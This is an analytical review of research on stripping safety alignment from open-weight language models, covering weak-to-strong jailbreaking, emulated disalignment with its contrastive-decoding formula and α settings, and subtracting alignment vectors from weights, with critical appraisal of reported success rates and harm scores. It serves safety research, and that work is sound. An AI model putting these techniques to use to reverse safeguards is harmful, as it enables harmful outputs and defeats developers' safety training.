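Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 answers to MaliciousInstruct questions from the steered 13-billion-weight model. For all 100 answers, the workers agreed with the automatic phrase test on whether the attack had succeeded. This is reassuring about the main result, but it is weak evidence that the phrase test can tell successes from failures, because the attack's success rate on that set was 99%. A test that called every answer a success would have agreed with the workers almost as well.

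### How harmful the answers are

The success rate also can't show whether the large model contributes anything. The small unsafe Llama 2 model answers 96.5% of AdvBench requests on its own. Somebody who has that model already has a model that doesn't refuse, and the reason to bring in a large one is to get better answers. For this the harm ratings matter more. These are the average GPT-4 ratings for AdvBench, from a random 30% of the answers:

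| Target model | Without attack | Small unsafe model alone | Target under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 1.05 | 3.47 | 3.84 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 1.00 | 3.47 | 4.07 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion weights | 3.12 | not reported | 4.23 |
| InternLM, 20 billion weights | 3.37 | 3.87 | 4.54 |
| Baichuan 2, 13 billion weights | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.21 |

The steered model always scores higher than its small unsafe helper, which supports the idea that the large model adds something. But the small model alone already gets most of the way from refusal to full compliance. For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, the rating rises from 3.47 for the helper to 4.07 for the steered model, out of a possible 5. Zhao and colleagues consider half a point a discernible increase in harm and detail. The gain of 0.60 meets that standard, but the 13-billion-weight model's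 gain of 0.37 doesn't.

It is hard to know how much a half-point higher score would help someone with bad intentions. The researchers illustrate the difference with one pair of answers about tax fraud. GPT-4 gave the small model's answer a 4 and the large model's answer a 5, the score for complete compliance. The printed part of the large model's answer, which most adults could have written, says that people commit tax fraud by filing false returns or by filing none, and warns that the authorities catch and prosecute them. The researchers told GPT-4 to rate whether an answer violates Meta's usage policy and does what the user asked, not whether it would help anyone to do it.

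The paper's second automatic score comes from a reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences between answers. Its sign is reversed so that a higher number means a more harmful answer. To check both automatic scores, Zhao and colleagues compared them with crowd workers' ratings of the same 100 answers on a scale from 0 to 5. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward model and 0.47 for GPT-4, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They call this a strong positive correlation, though squaring the figures shows that each score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings. Two workers rated each answer, and the researchers kept the higher rating, which lowers the risk of missing harm but raises the human figures.

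The correlations may understate how good the scores are in general, because nearly all 100 answers were harmful, and it is harder to rank similar answers than to tell a refusal from a set of instructions. Wang and colleagues used a more varied sample of 120 answers, some from attacked models and some from unattacked ones, and two of them rated each answer by hand. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated the answers with the instructions that Zhao and colleagues had used. Its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.81, compared with only 0.46 for the reward model. The GPT ratings are therefore the better evidence, although they ran high, averaging 2.88 against the human average of 1.48. The GPT scale starts at 1 and the human scale at 0, which explains only part of the gap.

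### Whether the small model is doing the work

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the attack merely makes a large model repeat what a small unsafe one would have written by comparing the wording of their answers. One of their measures, BLEU, comes from research on machine translation and scores how many short sequences of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The steered models scored between 0.16 and 0.21. The researchers note that translators regard anything above 0.3 as reasonably similar, and they conclude that the large models aren't copying. The scores do rule out word-for-word copying, but the large models could still be giving the small model's content in different words. A measure that compares the meaning of sentences gave much higher figures, between 0.79 and 0.87. Without knowing how similar the small unsafe model's answers are to each other when it answers the same question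 twice, we can't say whether a BLEU score of 0.2 is low.

Another of their experiments also bears on the question, though they ran it to test the attack on a broader range of harmful requests. They used 330 requests from SALAD-Bench across 66 categories and 450 from SORRY-Bench across 45.

| | SALAD-Bench: success rate | SALAD-Bench: harm score | SORRY-Bench: success rate | SORRY-Bench: harm score |
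|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights, no attack | 13.9% | 1.05 | 12.8% | 0.90 |
| Small unsafe model alone | 94.6% | 2.29 | 94.1% | 2.37 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights, attacked | 96.5% | 3.11 | 96.2% | 2.82 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights, attacked | 97.2% | 3.32 | 97.1% | 2.97 |

The success rates again hardly differ between the small model and the large ones, but the harm scores rise with the size of the target on both sets. The largest model scores 1.03 higher than the small one on SALAD-Bench and 0.60 higher on SORRY-Bench, well beyond the reported margins of error of about 0.14. This is better evidence than the wording comparison that the size of the target matters. But the scores come from the reward model, which may simply be reacting to longer or better-written text.

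### Whether the large model keeps its ability

No experiment tested the most worrying reading of these results, that an attacker gets the full ability of the large model without its refusals. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on arithmetic word problems and a test of truthfulness, but only on a version of Llama 2 that they had trained to resist the attack, to check that their defense hadn't damaged it.

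There are ways to do it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around the difficulty of grading harmful answers by making harmless questions off limits. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, for which the right answers are known, then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

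jailbreak tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the jailbroken model) ÷ accuracy of the original model

The tax is calculated only from the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect it. If a model solves 90% of the problems before the jailbreak and 45% of those it answers afterward, the tax is 50%.

Across the eight attacks tested, the loss of accuracy varied greatly, even among attacks that got past refusals about equally well. Filling the prompt with examples of a model complying barely reduced accuracy, while some attacks that use a second model to rewrite the request cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%.

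Nikolić and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong jailbreaking, and the result is hard to predict. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged, so it avoids the garbling that probably accounts for the worst losses. If the small models agree after the opening, the large model's own predictions decide the rest. But the small models keep adjusting every token to the end, and α = 1.5 magnifies any remaining disagreement. This could hurt performance in mathematics, where one wrong digit in the middle spoils the result. In the proxy-tuning experiments, the borrowed shift closed only about half the gap between the untuned and tuned models on arithmetic. The task there was different because the large model had never been tuned, but the result is a reason not to assume that steering leaves the large model's abilities intact.

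More recent work suggests that any such loss may shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The smallest, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Losses were larger on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning than on tasks that needed recall. All of these jailbreaks work through the prompt, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to an attack on decoding. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume, when arguing that a model is safe, that a jailbreak would make it much less capable. This seems sensible for weak-to-strong jailbreaking too, as long as nobody has measured how much capability it removes.

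### Independent tests and newer models

Only one independent test of the attack seems to have been published, and it found a much smaller effect. Wang and colleagues ran weak-to-strong jailbreaking on four small models as a point of comparison for their own method, using the settings in the published code. These are the average GPT-4o-mini ratings for AdvBench, from 1 to 5:

| Target model | Without attack | Under attack |
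|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion weights | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 1.40 | 2.38 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 3.04 | 3.82 |

The attack made every model more harmful, but none of the Llama models came close to the 3.84 and 4.07 that Zhao and colleagues report for theirs. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for a stricter rating that depends on how informative and coherent the harmful answer is. This rating rose from 0.39 to 1.26 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The attack had no visible effect on a version of that model with an added defense called circuit breakers. Its harm rating was 1.37 with the attack and 1.40 without it.

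The gap may have several causes. For the Llama 3 target, the steering models had about 1 billion weights, and Zhao and colleagues' own success rate fell to 74.0% with models of about that size. The targets were also small, and a small target has less knowledge to add to the answer. Researchers presenting a new attack also have little reason to tune an old one. The results suggest that the attack is less dependable than its headline rate implies, and that its success depends a good deal on how well someone prepares the small unsafe model. They don't refute the original findings, which concern larger targets and larger steering models.

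In a summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the attack made "even the most advanced models" produce unsafe content more than 99% of the time, but their experiments don't support this. All five main targets date from 2023 or are based on models from that year. The newest model they attacked was Llama 3, and they report a rate of over 95% for it. None of the targets was among the most advanced models when the paper appeared in the conference proceedings in 2025.

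There appears to be no published test of the attack on a model from 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues attacked two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models but left weak-to-strong jailbreaking out of that comparison. Some newer models also reason at length before they reply. The small models would have to steer that reasoning as well as the reply, and they could do so only if they had learned to reason in a similar format.

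Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), reviewing jailbreaks with autonomous AI systems in mind, report that newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably than the older ones on which researchers first studied many jailbreaks. In their experiments on two small open models with nine kinds of attack, good behavior on plain requests didn't guarantee that a model would withstand a jailbreak. They mainly consider attackers who control a model's inputs but not the model itself, whereas someone who steers the decoding of an open-weight model has much more control.

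## Reversing alignment at decoding time with the base model

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking works best with a small model that has been trained to stop refusing. When Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary Llama 2 base model instead, the attack succeeded much less often. Emulated disalignment needs no training. Zhou and colleagues take an existing aligned model and the base model it came from, and generate text from the base model while pushing its predictions away from the aligned model's.

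Weak-to-strong jailbreaking starts from a model that refuses and makes it comply, whereas emulated disalignment starts from a base model and makes it more harmful than it already was.

The arithmetic is nearly the same as in weak-to-strong jailbreaking, though. If the same aligned model serves as both the target and the small safe model in the weak-to-strong formula, and its base version serves as the unsafe helper, then at α = 1 the aligned model cancels out and leaves the base model. With α above 1, the result goes past the base model, which is emulated disalignment. Zhou and colleagues count α from the base model, so their α = 0.5 corresponds to α = 1.5 in the weak-to-strong formula.

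### From a reward to a formula

The derivation begins with a standard description of alignment training. A reward function r gives every response y to a prompt x a score, which is high for good responses and low for harmful ones. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) over π's responses − KL(π ‖ p_base)

The KL term penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, so that training it for high reward doesn't erode its fluency and knowledge. Developers normally choose a weight for this penalty, but the formula can omit the weight because scaling the reward by a constant has the same effect.

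This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the two terms together equal the average, over π's responses, of log [p_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)) ÷ π(y|x)]. That average is highest when π is proportional to the numerator, which gives

p_aligned(y|x) = p_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to one. A response with a reward of 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before, and one with a reward of −2 becomes 7.4 times less likely, in both cases before rescaling.

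Taking logarithms and rearranging recovers the reward from the two models:

r(x, y) = log p_aligned(y|x) − log p_base(y|x) + log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which responses score higher. Apart from that constant, the reward is the logit shift summed over the whole response. Emulated fine-tuning uses this quantity to make a large base model behave better.

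Zhou and colleagues use it to make a model behave worse. They ask which model would result from training the base model to earn as little of this reward as possible, and they call such training disalignment. It maximizes

average of −α × r(x, y) over π's responses − KL(π ‖ p_base)

where α sets how much the reversed reward counts against the penalty. The problem has the same form as before, with −αr in place of r, so it has the same kind of solution:

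p_disaligned(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x) × exp(−α r(x, y)) = p_base(y|x)^(1+α) ÷ p_aligned(y|x)^α

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling. The formula gives the result of the training from the two existing models, so no training is needed.

The subtraction recovers the reward that would have produced the aligned model if training had followed the first formula exactly. Developers don't always train this way, so the reward is partly an interpretation. Vicuna, for instance, learned by imitating ChatGPT, without an explicit reward function.

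### Past the base model

Suppose only three tokens can start the answer to a harmful request, one of which begins a refusal. The numbers are again invented, and α is 0.5.

| | Refusal | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Base^1.5 ÷ aligned^0.5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After rescaling | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The aligned model refuses 80% of the time and the base model 20%, but their combination refuses only 6% of the time.

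A refusal is half as likely as token 2 under the base model and eight times as likely under the aligned model, so alignment multiplied the odds by 16. Setting α to 0.5 moves the base model half that distance (on a logarithmic scale) in the opposite direction. This divides its odds by the square root of 16, making a refusal one eighth as likely as token 2. Setting α to 1 moves it the full distance, and refusals fall to about 1.5%. On a line with the aligned model at −1 and the base model at 0, emulated disalignment is at α, on the far side of the base model.

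Developers can also use this line to adjust how strongly a model is aligned without retraining it, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) propose in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They call the position on the line λ, with the unaligned model at 0 and the aligned one at 1, so emulated disalignment sits at λ = −α. When asked how to make a fake credit card, their model complied at λ = 0, refused with a warning at 1, and at 10 still warned the user but ran words together and lost coherence. They also proved that retraining with a weaker KL penalty gives a model further along the same line, which matters for the claim that alignment backfires.

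### Why one token at a time is only approximate

The formula is exact only for whole responses. Like emulated fine-tuning, emulated disalignment approximates it by applying it to each token separately:

p_new(token) ∝ p_base(token)^(1+α) ÷ p_aligned(token)^α

The token-by-token rule ignores how later tokens will differ between the models. Suppose a response has two tokens, and both models choose A or B as the first with equal probability. After A, the base model continues harmfully 50% of the time and the aligned model 10% of the time. After B, both models continue identically and harmlessly. With α = 1, the token-by-token rule leaves the first choice at 50%, because the models agree there, and then picks the harmful continuation of A 90% of the time, so 45% of responses are harmful. Under the exact formula, 66% are harmful, because it applies to the probabilities of whole responses and so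 puts more weight on A, after which the models differ.

The known mathematical bound on this error is loose, so the case for the approximation rests on experiments. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that moving along the line token by token, toward more or less alignment, gave a model that behaved very similarly to one they had retrained. The error should also be small if two models disagree only over the first few tokens, as Llama 2 and its chat version mostly do, because there is then little later disagreement to ignore. The approximation may be less accurate for an aligned model that differs from its base throughout the answer.

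### Four pairs of models

The main experiment used four pairs of models with 7 billion weights each. Three paired a pretrained model with an aligned one: Llama 1 with Vicuna, Llama 2 with the Llama 2 chat model, and Mistral with Mistral Instruct. The fourth paired Alpaca, a version of Llama 1 tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse, with Beaver, a version of Alpaca with added safety training. Zhou and colleagues single out the Llama 2 chat model as explicitly optimized for safety and note that Mistral Instruct depends on a system prompt to reinforce its safety.

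The requests came from three public collections: Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, ToxicChat, which draws on real conversations with a chatbot, and a set that OpenAI uses to evaluate content moderation. The researchers took 200 requests labeled harmful and 200 labeled harmless from each, and ran everything five times. They classified the answers with OpenAI's moderation tool, which uses only the answer, and Llama Guard, which also uses the request. Emulated disalignment had the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of 48 comparisons, which covered four model pairs, three collections, two kinds of request and two classifiers.

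It competed with three other methods that need no training. One was the base model with a system prompt instructing it to be malicious, which is also what emulated disalignment amounts to at α = 0. Another was the aligned model with the same instruction. In the third, the researchers applied the formula to the base model alone, using a copy instructed to be harmless in place of the aligned model. The table gives the share of answers that the classifiers flagged as harmful, averaged over all requests and both classifiers:

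| Family | Aligned model, malicious prompt | Base model, malicious prompt | Base model against itself | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, this doubles the harmfulness of the base models. Alpaca's rate slightly more than doubles, but the other three rise by 64 to 76%. The average increase across all four is about 84%, so "doubles" somewhat overstates it.

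The increase also comes disproportionately from harmless requests. Averaging the published rates separately for the two kinds of request gives this:

| Family | Harmful requests: base model | Harmful requests: attack | Harmless requests: base model | Harmless requests: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 32% | 43% | 7% | 22% |
| Llama 2 | 32% | 46% | 11% | 28% |
| Mistral | 27% | 38% | 3% | 16% |
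| Alpaca | 42% | 62% | 13% | 53% |

The attack raises the rate of harmful answers by a third to a half on harmful requests, and roughly three- to fourfold, from a low base, on harmless ones. In theory, reversing the reward on a harmless question should only make the answer less helpful. Zhou and colleagues explain that the malicious prompt tends to produce a few hostile tokens at the start, and the models then continue the hostile text. In one example, a question about why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving set off a tirade against Americans. Such answers are offensive but have no practical use.

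### How much the aligned model contributes

The column "Base model against itself" in the first of these tables shows how much of the effect needs no aligned model. Contrasting the base model with a well-behaved copy of itself gives 55% of the total gain for Llama 1, 43% for Llama 2, two thirds for Alpaca, and only 14% for Mistral. The aligned model adds something, and the researchers checked that five examples of safe answers in the harmless copy's prompt couldn't replace it. But the result reflects both the reversal of safety training and a general feature of contrasting two sources of text.

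For the three pretrained families, the base model alone matched the basic version of emulated disalignment when its prompt included five examples of harmful answers. The attack also improved with the same examples, so it keeps an advantage over an equally well-prompted base model.

### Why these rates look so low beside 99%

Zhao and colleagues report success rates above 99%, while the highest average for emulated disalignment is 57.6%. This doesn't show that it is the weaker attack, because the two studies measured success differently. Zhao and colleagues' phrase test can count a vague or irrelevant answer as a success, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted an answer only if a classifier flagged its content. A base model that never refuses can therefore still have a harmful rate of 20% under the classifier.

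The requests differ too. Half of those in the emulated disalignment averages are harmless, while AdvBench contains only harmful instructions. Some of the requests labeled harmful don't ask for dangerous help either. One asks what the assistant knows about abandoned buildings, which most models can answer truthfully without harm. The attack's answer drifted into remarks about race and rape.

The results also vary a good deal with the choice of classifier. On the harmful requests from Anthropic's data, Llama Guard flagged 60.2% of the Llama 2 pair's answers, while OpenAI's tool flagged 35.5% of the same answers. A fair comparison with weak-to-strong jailbreaking would need the same models, requests and judge for both attacks, but Zhou and colleagues didn't run that attack. Their closest comparison with a training-based alternative was a separate experiment with models they trained themselves.

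### Pairs from different families

Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, so the researchers could also combine the base model of one family with the aligned model of another. They kept α the same for all nine pairs:

| Base model | Without the attack | Against Vicuna | Against Llama 2 chat | Against Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5% | 32.0% | 33.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% | 31.8% |
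| Alpaca | 27.4% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 47.0% |

Every combination was more harmful than the base model alone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that pairs from the same family generally work better. That holds for Llama 2 and Alpaca, but only by about one percentage point, and Llama 1 did slightly better with the Llama 2 chat model than with Vicuna. The Llama 2 chat model was the best or second-best partner for every base model. This fits the idea that more thorough safety training gives the attack more to reverse, though the evidence comes from a single chat model that differs from the others in many ways.

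The pairs are also less varied than they seem, because Vicuna, Alpaca and Beaver all descend from Llama 1. Only the combinations with Llama 2 mix models that were pretrained separately.

### When the push is too strong

Raising α makes the answers more harmful up to a point and then less harmful. Zhou and colleagues found this in all four families and in Llama 2 pairs with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They compare it to over-optimization in ordinary training, which raises a reward so far that the answers stop being good by any other measure. In one example, the hostile answer became repetitive as α rose, and at α = 1 it turned into strings of asterisks.

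One reason may be that dividing by a very small probability gives a very large number, so tokens that the aligned model almost never uses can become the most likely. Suppose the base model gives a meaningless symbol a probability of 0.1% and the aligned model gives it 0.0001%, while both give a sensible word 40%. With α = 0.5, the symbol's weight before rescaling is 0.03, against 0.40 for the word. With α = 1, the symbol's weight rises to 1.00, which makes it more likely than the word. Alignment also teaches a model to answer the question it received in an orderly way, and a large α reverses that along with the safety training.

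The Alpaca pair's answers stayed readable at a much larger α than the other pairs' answers because Alpaca had already learned to follow instructions before the safety training. The difference between it and Beaver therefore contains less of what makes an answer readable.

### The claim that safer models become more harmful

Zhou and colleagues subtitle their paper "Safety Alignment for Large Language Models May Backfire!" They mean that the more effort a developer puts into making a model safe, the more harm the model can do if someone reverses the alignment. They trained their own models to test this because the released models differ in too many respects.

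The researchers began with a base model trained on both the preferred and the rejected answers in Anthropic's data. From it they produced seven aligned models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The seven differed only in how heavily training weighted the preferences relative to the KL penalty, over a 64-fold range. The researchers then trained seven more models with the preferences reversed, to disalign them through actual training. They also applied emulated disalignment to each of the seven aligned models with five values of α. A reward model trained on the same data scored the answers to harmful requests.

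Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful the reversed one became, and values of α above 1 strengthened the effect. At α = 1 and above, emulated disalignment produced more harmful answers than real training with reversed preferences, although in theory it only approximates that training.

The pattern did not hold at the strongest setting. The reversed version of the safest model was far less harmful than the directly trained one, and an α above 1 widened the gap. Its answers tended to be very short, which left little room for harmful content. Only a small α still worked well at this setting. Zhou and colleagues suspect that extreme harmfulness requires changes across a whole response, which a token-by-token rule can't make. The two-token example above illustrates this limitation.

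The experiment tests the claim on one dataset and one base model, and the score comes from the same data as the training. A model that has learned to get a low score isn't necessarily more dangerous in practice.

In the exact theory, better alignment increases the harm from reversal at a fixed α but doesn't raise the maximum. Training with twice the strength doubles the reward, so log p_aligned − log p_base also doubles, apart from the constant. Reversing the stronger model with α = 1 therefore gives exactly the same result as reversing the weaker one with α = 2. Only the product of the training strength and α matters, and an attacker can choose α freely. Better alignment could still help an attacker in practice, because a weakly aligned model gives a noisy difference that breaks down when α magnifies it, whereas a well-aligned one may give a cleaner difference. Zhou and colleagues' experiment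 doesn't separate these two explanations, though they found that the safest models need a smaller α, as we would expect if only the product matters.

### Later evidence

A newer test of the same formula, in the ALE paper (October 2026), supports this reading. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz used Qwen3-8B (2025) and versions of it tuned to write either safer or less safe code. As α increased, the failure rate rose at very different speeds, and faster for versions that had trained longer. But when they plotted the rate against the KL divergence from the base model, the six curves roughly coincided over about four powers of ten, so how far the predictions had moved mattered much more than how much training had produced the difference.

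The main example was a function that compares two secret values. A careless version leaks information about those values because its running time varies. In 2,000 samples, neither the base model nor the tuned one typically made this mistake. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples contained it.

Reversal can make a rare failure common, but the failures it produces aren't always the model's own. For longer programs, Reichherzer and colleagues checked whether the faulty programs that the tuned model wrote also appeared among those from the amplified model. In two of twelve cases, none did. Zhou and colleagues describe emulated disalignment as exposing the latent risks in a pair of models, but the result for code is a reason to be careful with that description, because the amplification itself may create some of the failures.

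In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri interpolate between a model and a less safe variant. They measure how often the model complies at points where compliance is common, then extrapolate to the released model, where compliance is too rare to count. This takes about one thirtieth of the samples that direct testing would.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* also tests the opposite direction, on a newer model. It starts from the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B and penalizes tokens that the base model prefers. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the ordinary aligned model and the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to 0.5 later on. With the penalty, it fell from 10 to 6. The paper treats this as a sign of lasting safety, but the penalty is bound to increase divergence from the base model,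 so the figures are better evidence of the penalty's strength than of safety.

West and Aydin (2024) also defend the broader idea that good behavior makes bad behavior easier. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, they argue that training a model to tell good from bad also isolates the difference between them, which an attacker can then flip while leaving everything else alone. One of their examples is steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to shift its answers toward a political position. The more clearly training separates the hidden states for good and bad answers, the more reliably the shift should work. Their article is an opinion piece based on other people's results, with no new experiments, and it leaves open how large the effect would be.

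By contrast, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fully aligned versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo still gave far fewer harmful answers after their refusal behavior was disabled, and did so without refusing. Mistral Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, either gave harmful answers or lost much of its general ability. The paper also reports that alignment concentrates the parts of a model responsible for harmful answers in a small set of weights, which can be removed with little loss of general ability. West and Aydin expect a cleaner separation between good and bad to help attackers, but here it makes the harmful part easier to remove.

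After training on incorrect answers in a narrow field, some models become malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If safety training made models easier to reverse, safety-trained models should be worse affected. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and found that it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Neither of these studies reversed a model's predictions at decoding time, so they are more relevant to the general paradox than to the formula.

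Emulated disalignment is also a limited example of safety training backfiring, because it needs the predictions of both models, so anyone who can run it already has the less safe one. Reichherzer and colleagues make the same point about their own method. For the three pretrained families, safety training let someone make an available base model somewhat more harmful, but that person could already make it about as harmful with five examples.

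## Subtracting the alignment difference from the weights

Emulated disalignment has to run two models for every token it generates. Someone with both sets of weights could instead try to subtract the alignment vector from the aligned model's weights once and save the result as a single model that runs on ordinary software. This is a form of task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues developed to improve models with little compute.

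### Adding and removing a behavior

Ilharco and colleagues train a pretrained model further on one task, then subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference is the task vector τ, and adding a multiple of it to a model edits that model's behavior:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_pretrained

θ_new = θ + λτ

A positive λ adds the behavior and a negative λ removes it. The researchers chose the size of λ by trying values on examples kept out of the final test.

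To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they trained it on toxic online comments, computed the task vector and subtracted that vector from the original model. They then used an automatic classifier to check 1,000 outputs from each version for toxicity. Perplexity, the last column of the table, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
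|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction cut toxic outputs to a sixth of their original level and barely reduced fluency. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. In a similar experiment on an image model, subtracting the vectors for eight recognition tasks lowered average accuracy on those tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a general test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

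### From the aligned model back to the base

For the alignment vector τ = θ_aligned − θ_base, subtraction gives

θ_new = θ_aligned − λτ = (1 − λ) θ_aligned + λ θ_base

Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the base model and 0.34 in the aligned one, so its entry in τ is 0.04. With λ = 0.5 the weight becomes 0.32, halfway between the two. With λ = 1 it becomes 0.30. Every other weight also returns to its base value, so the result is the base model. With λ = 1.5 the weight becomes 0.28, lower than in either model.

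Computing τ requires the base model, so an outside attacker can do it only if the developer has published that model. Setting λ to 1 then just reproduces the base model, which anyone can already download. Subtraction therefore offers an attacker something new only if λ is above 1, or if the attacker subtracts τ from a different model, such as a medical or coding model later made from the aligned one.

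In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) blended the weights of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model and its chat version in 20 steps. They tested each blend on 80 AdvBench requests and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list. Blends close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model. The base model complied much more often. When the researchers used the chat model's prompt format, some of the base model's responses were wrongly counted as refusals because it repeated the system prompt, which contains phrases on the list.

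The model's predictions may have changed even along the flat stretch near the chat model. Peng and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, so an answer changes only when a different token becomes the most likely. Suppose the aligned model's margin in favor of refusing is 10, the base model's is −2, and the margin changes evenly between them. The model would refuse until the blend was five sixths of the way to the base model, then start complying. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. Safety held up close to the original weights and then collapsed abruptly, while general ability declined gradually. They call the safe region a "safety basin".

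*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends the aligned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) with their respective base models, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Scores on a toxic text test got worse as the base model's share grew, then leveled off near the base model's score. Scores on a hazardous knowledge test hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper calls the base model a "safety floor" and argues that any blend must be at least as safe as the base model, so publishing blends adds no new risk.

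That argument is convincing about knowledge, because blending two models can't create knowledge that neither had. It is weaker about usefulness to someone with bad intentions. A base model often fails to answer a question, whereas a blend could lose the aligned model's tendency to refuse but keep much of its skill at following instructions. Neither of the tests in the paper measures how well a model carries out a harmful request. The argument also doesn't apply when λ is above 1, because the result is no longer a blend.

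### Past the base model

Subtracting (1 + α)τ from the aligned model, which moves the weights past the base model, would give exactly the emulated disalignment formula if every token's log probability changed linearly along τ, apart from rescaling. Real models behave this way only for small changes in the weights, because the effects of larger changes aren't additive.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that subtracts enough of an alignment vector to move the weights past the base model and then measures how many harmful requests the result answers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* presents subtraction as a way to weaken unwanted behavior, such as toxic language or bias. It cites Ilharco and colleagues, who did not test subtraction on a model that had learned to refuse. The threat is therefore inferred from related results, which are mixed.

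The toxicity experiment on GPT-2 is the best evidence that extrapolation can work. The toxic, original and edited models lie on one line in weight space, with the original in the middle, and the edited model was less toxic than the original. Reversing alignment would arrange the models the same way, with the aligned model in place of the toxic one.

Subtraction has worked less well on larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) trains the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on toxic text and finds that simply subtracting the resulting vector doesn't reduce toxicity effectively. The paper attributes this to a component that the toxic vector shares with vectors for unrelated tasks, so subtracting enough to reduce toxicity also damages reasoning and general knowledge. Its own method first removes what the toxic vector has in common with the vectors of seven other models,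 some trained on physics books and Roman novels, and then subtracts the rest.

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, tried to make chat models safer by subtracting a harm vector, the difference in weights between a copy trained on harmful answers and the original chat model. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral on five sets of harmful requests. In nine of the ten comparisons, plain subtraction left the model slightly more willing to answer. On AdvBench, the attack success rate for Llama 2 rose from 19.81% to 21.73%. When they kept only the largest entries of the harm vector and set the rest to zero, the rate fell in all ten comparisons, to 12.88% for Llama 2 on AdvBench. Most of the vector was apparently noise that masked the useful part.

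These experiments show that moving a chat model away from a harmful version isn't enough to produce the opposite behavior. They push toward safety, though, so they don't directly test an attack, and making a model refuse more may be harder than making it refuse less. *LoX* (2025) also pushes toward safety, by extrapolating beyond the aligned model so that its refusals better survive later training.

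### Subtracting from a later model

Companies and hobbyists often take an aligned open-weight model and train it further for a special purpose. If δ is the change that this training makes, then

θ_specialist − τ = (θ_aligned + δ) − τ = θ_base + δ

The result has the specialist's training without the alignment, and there may be no public model like it. The algebra is exact, but that doesn't guarantee δ works when added to the base model. The specialist training adjusted a model that could already follow instructions, and some of what the model learned may depend on that ability.

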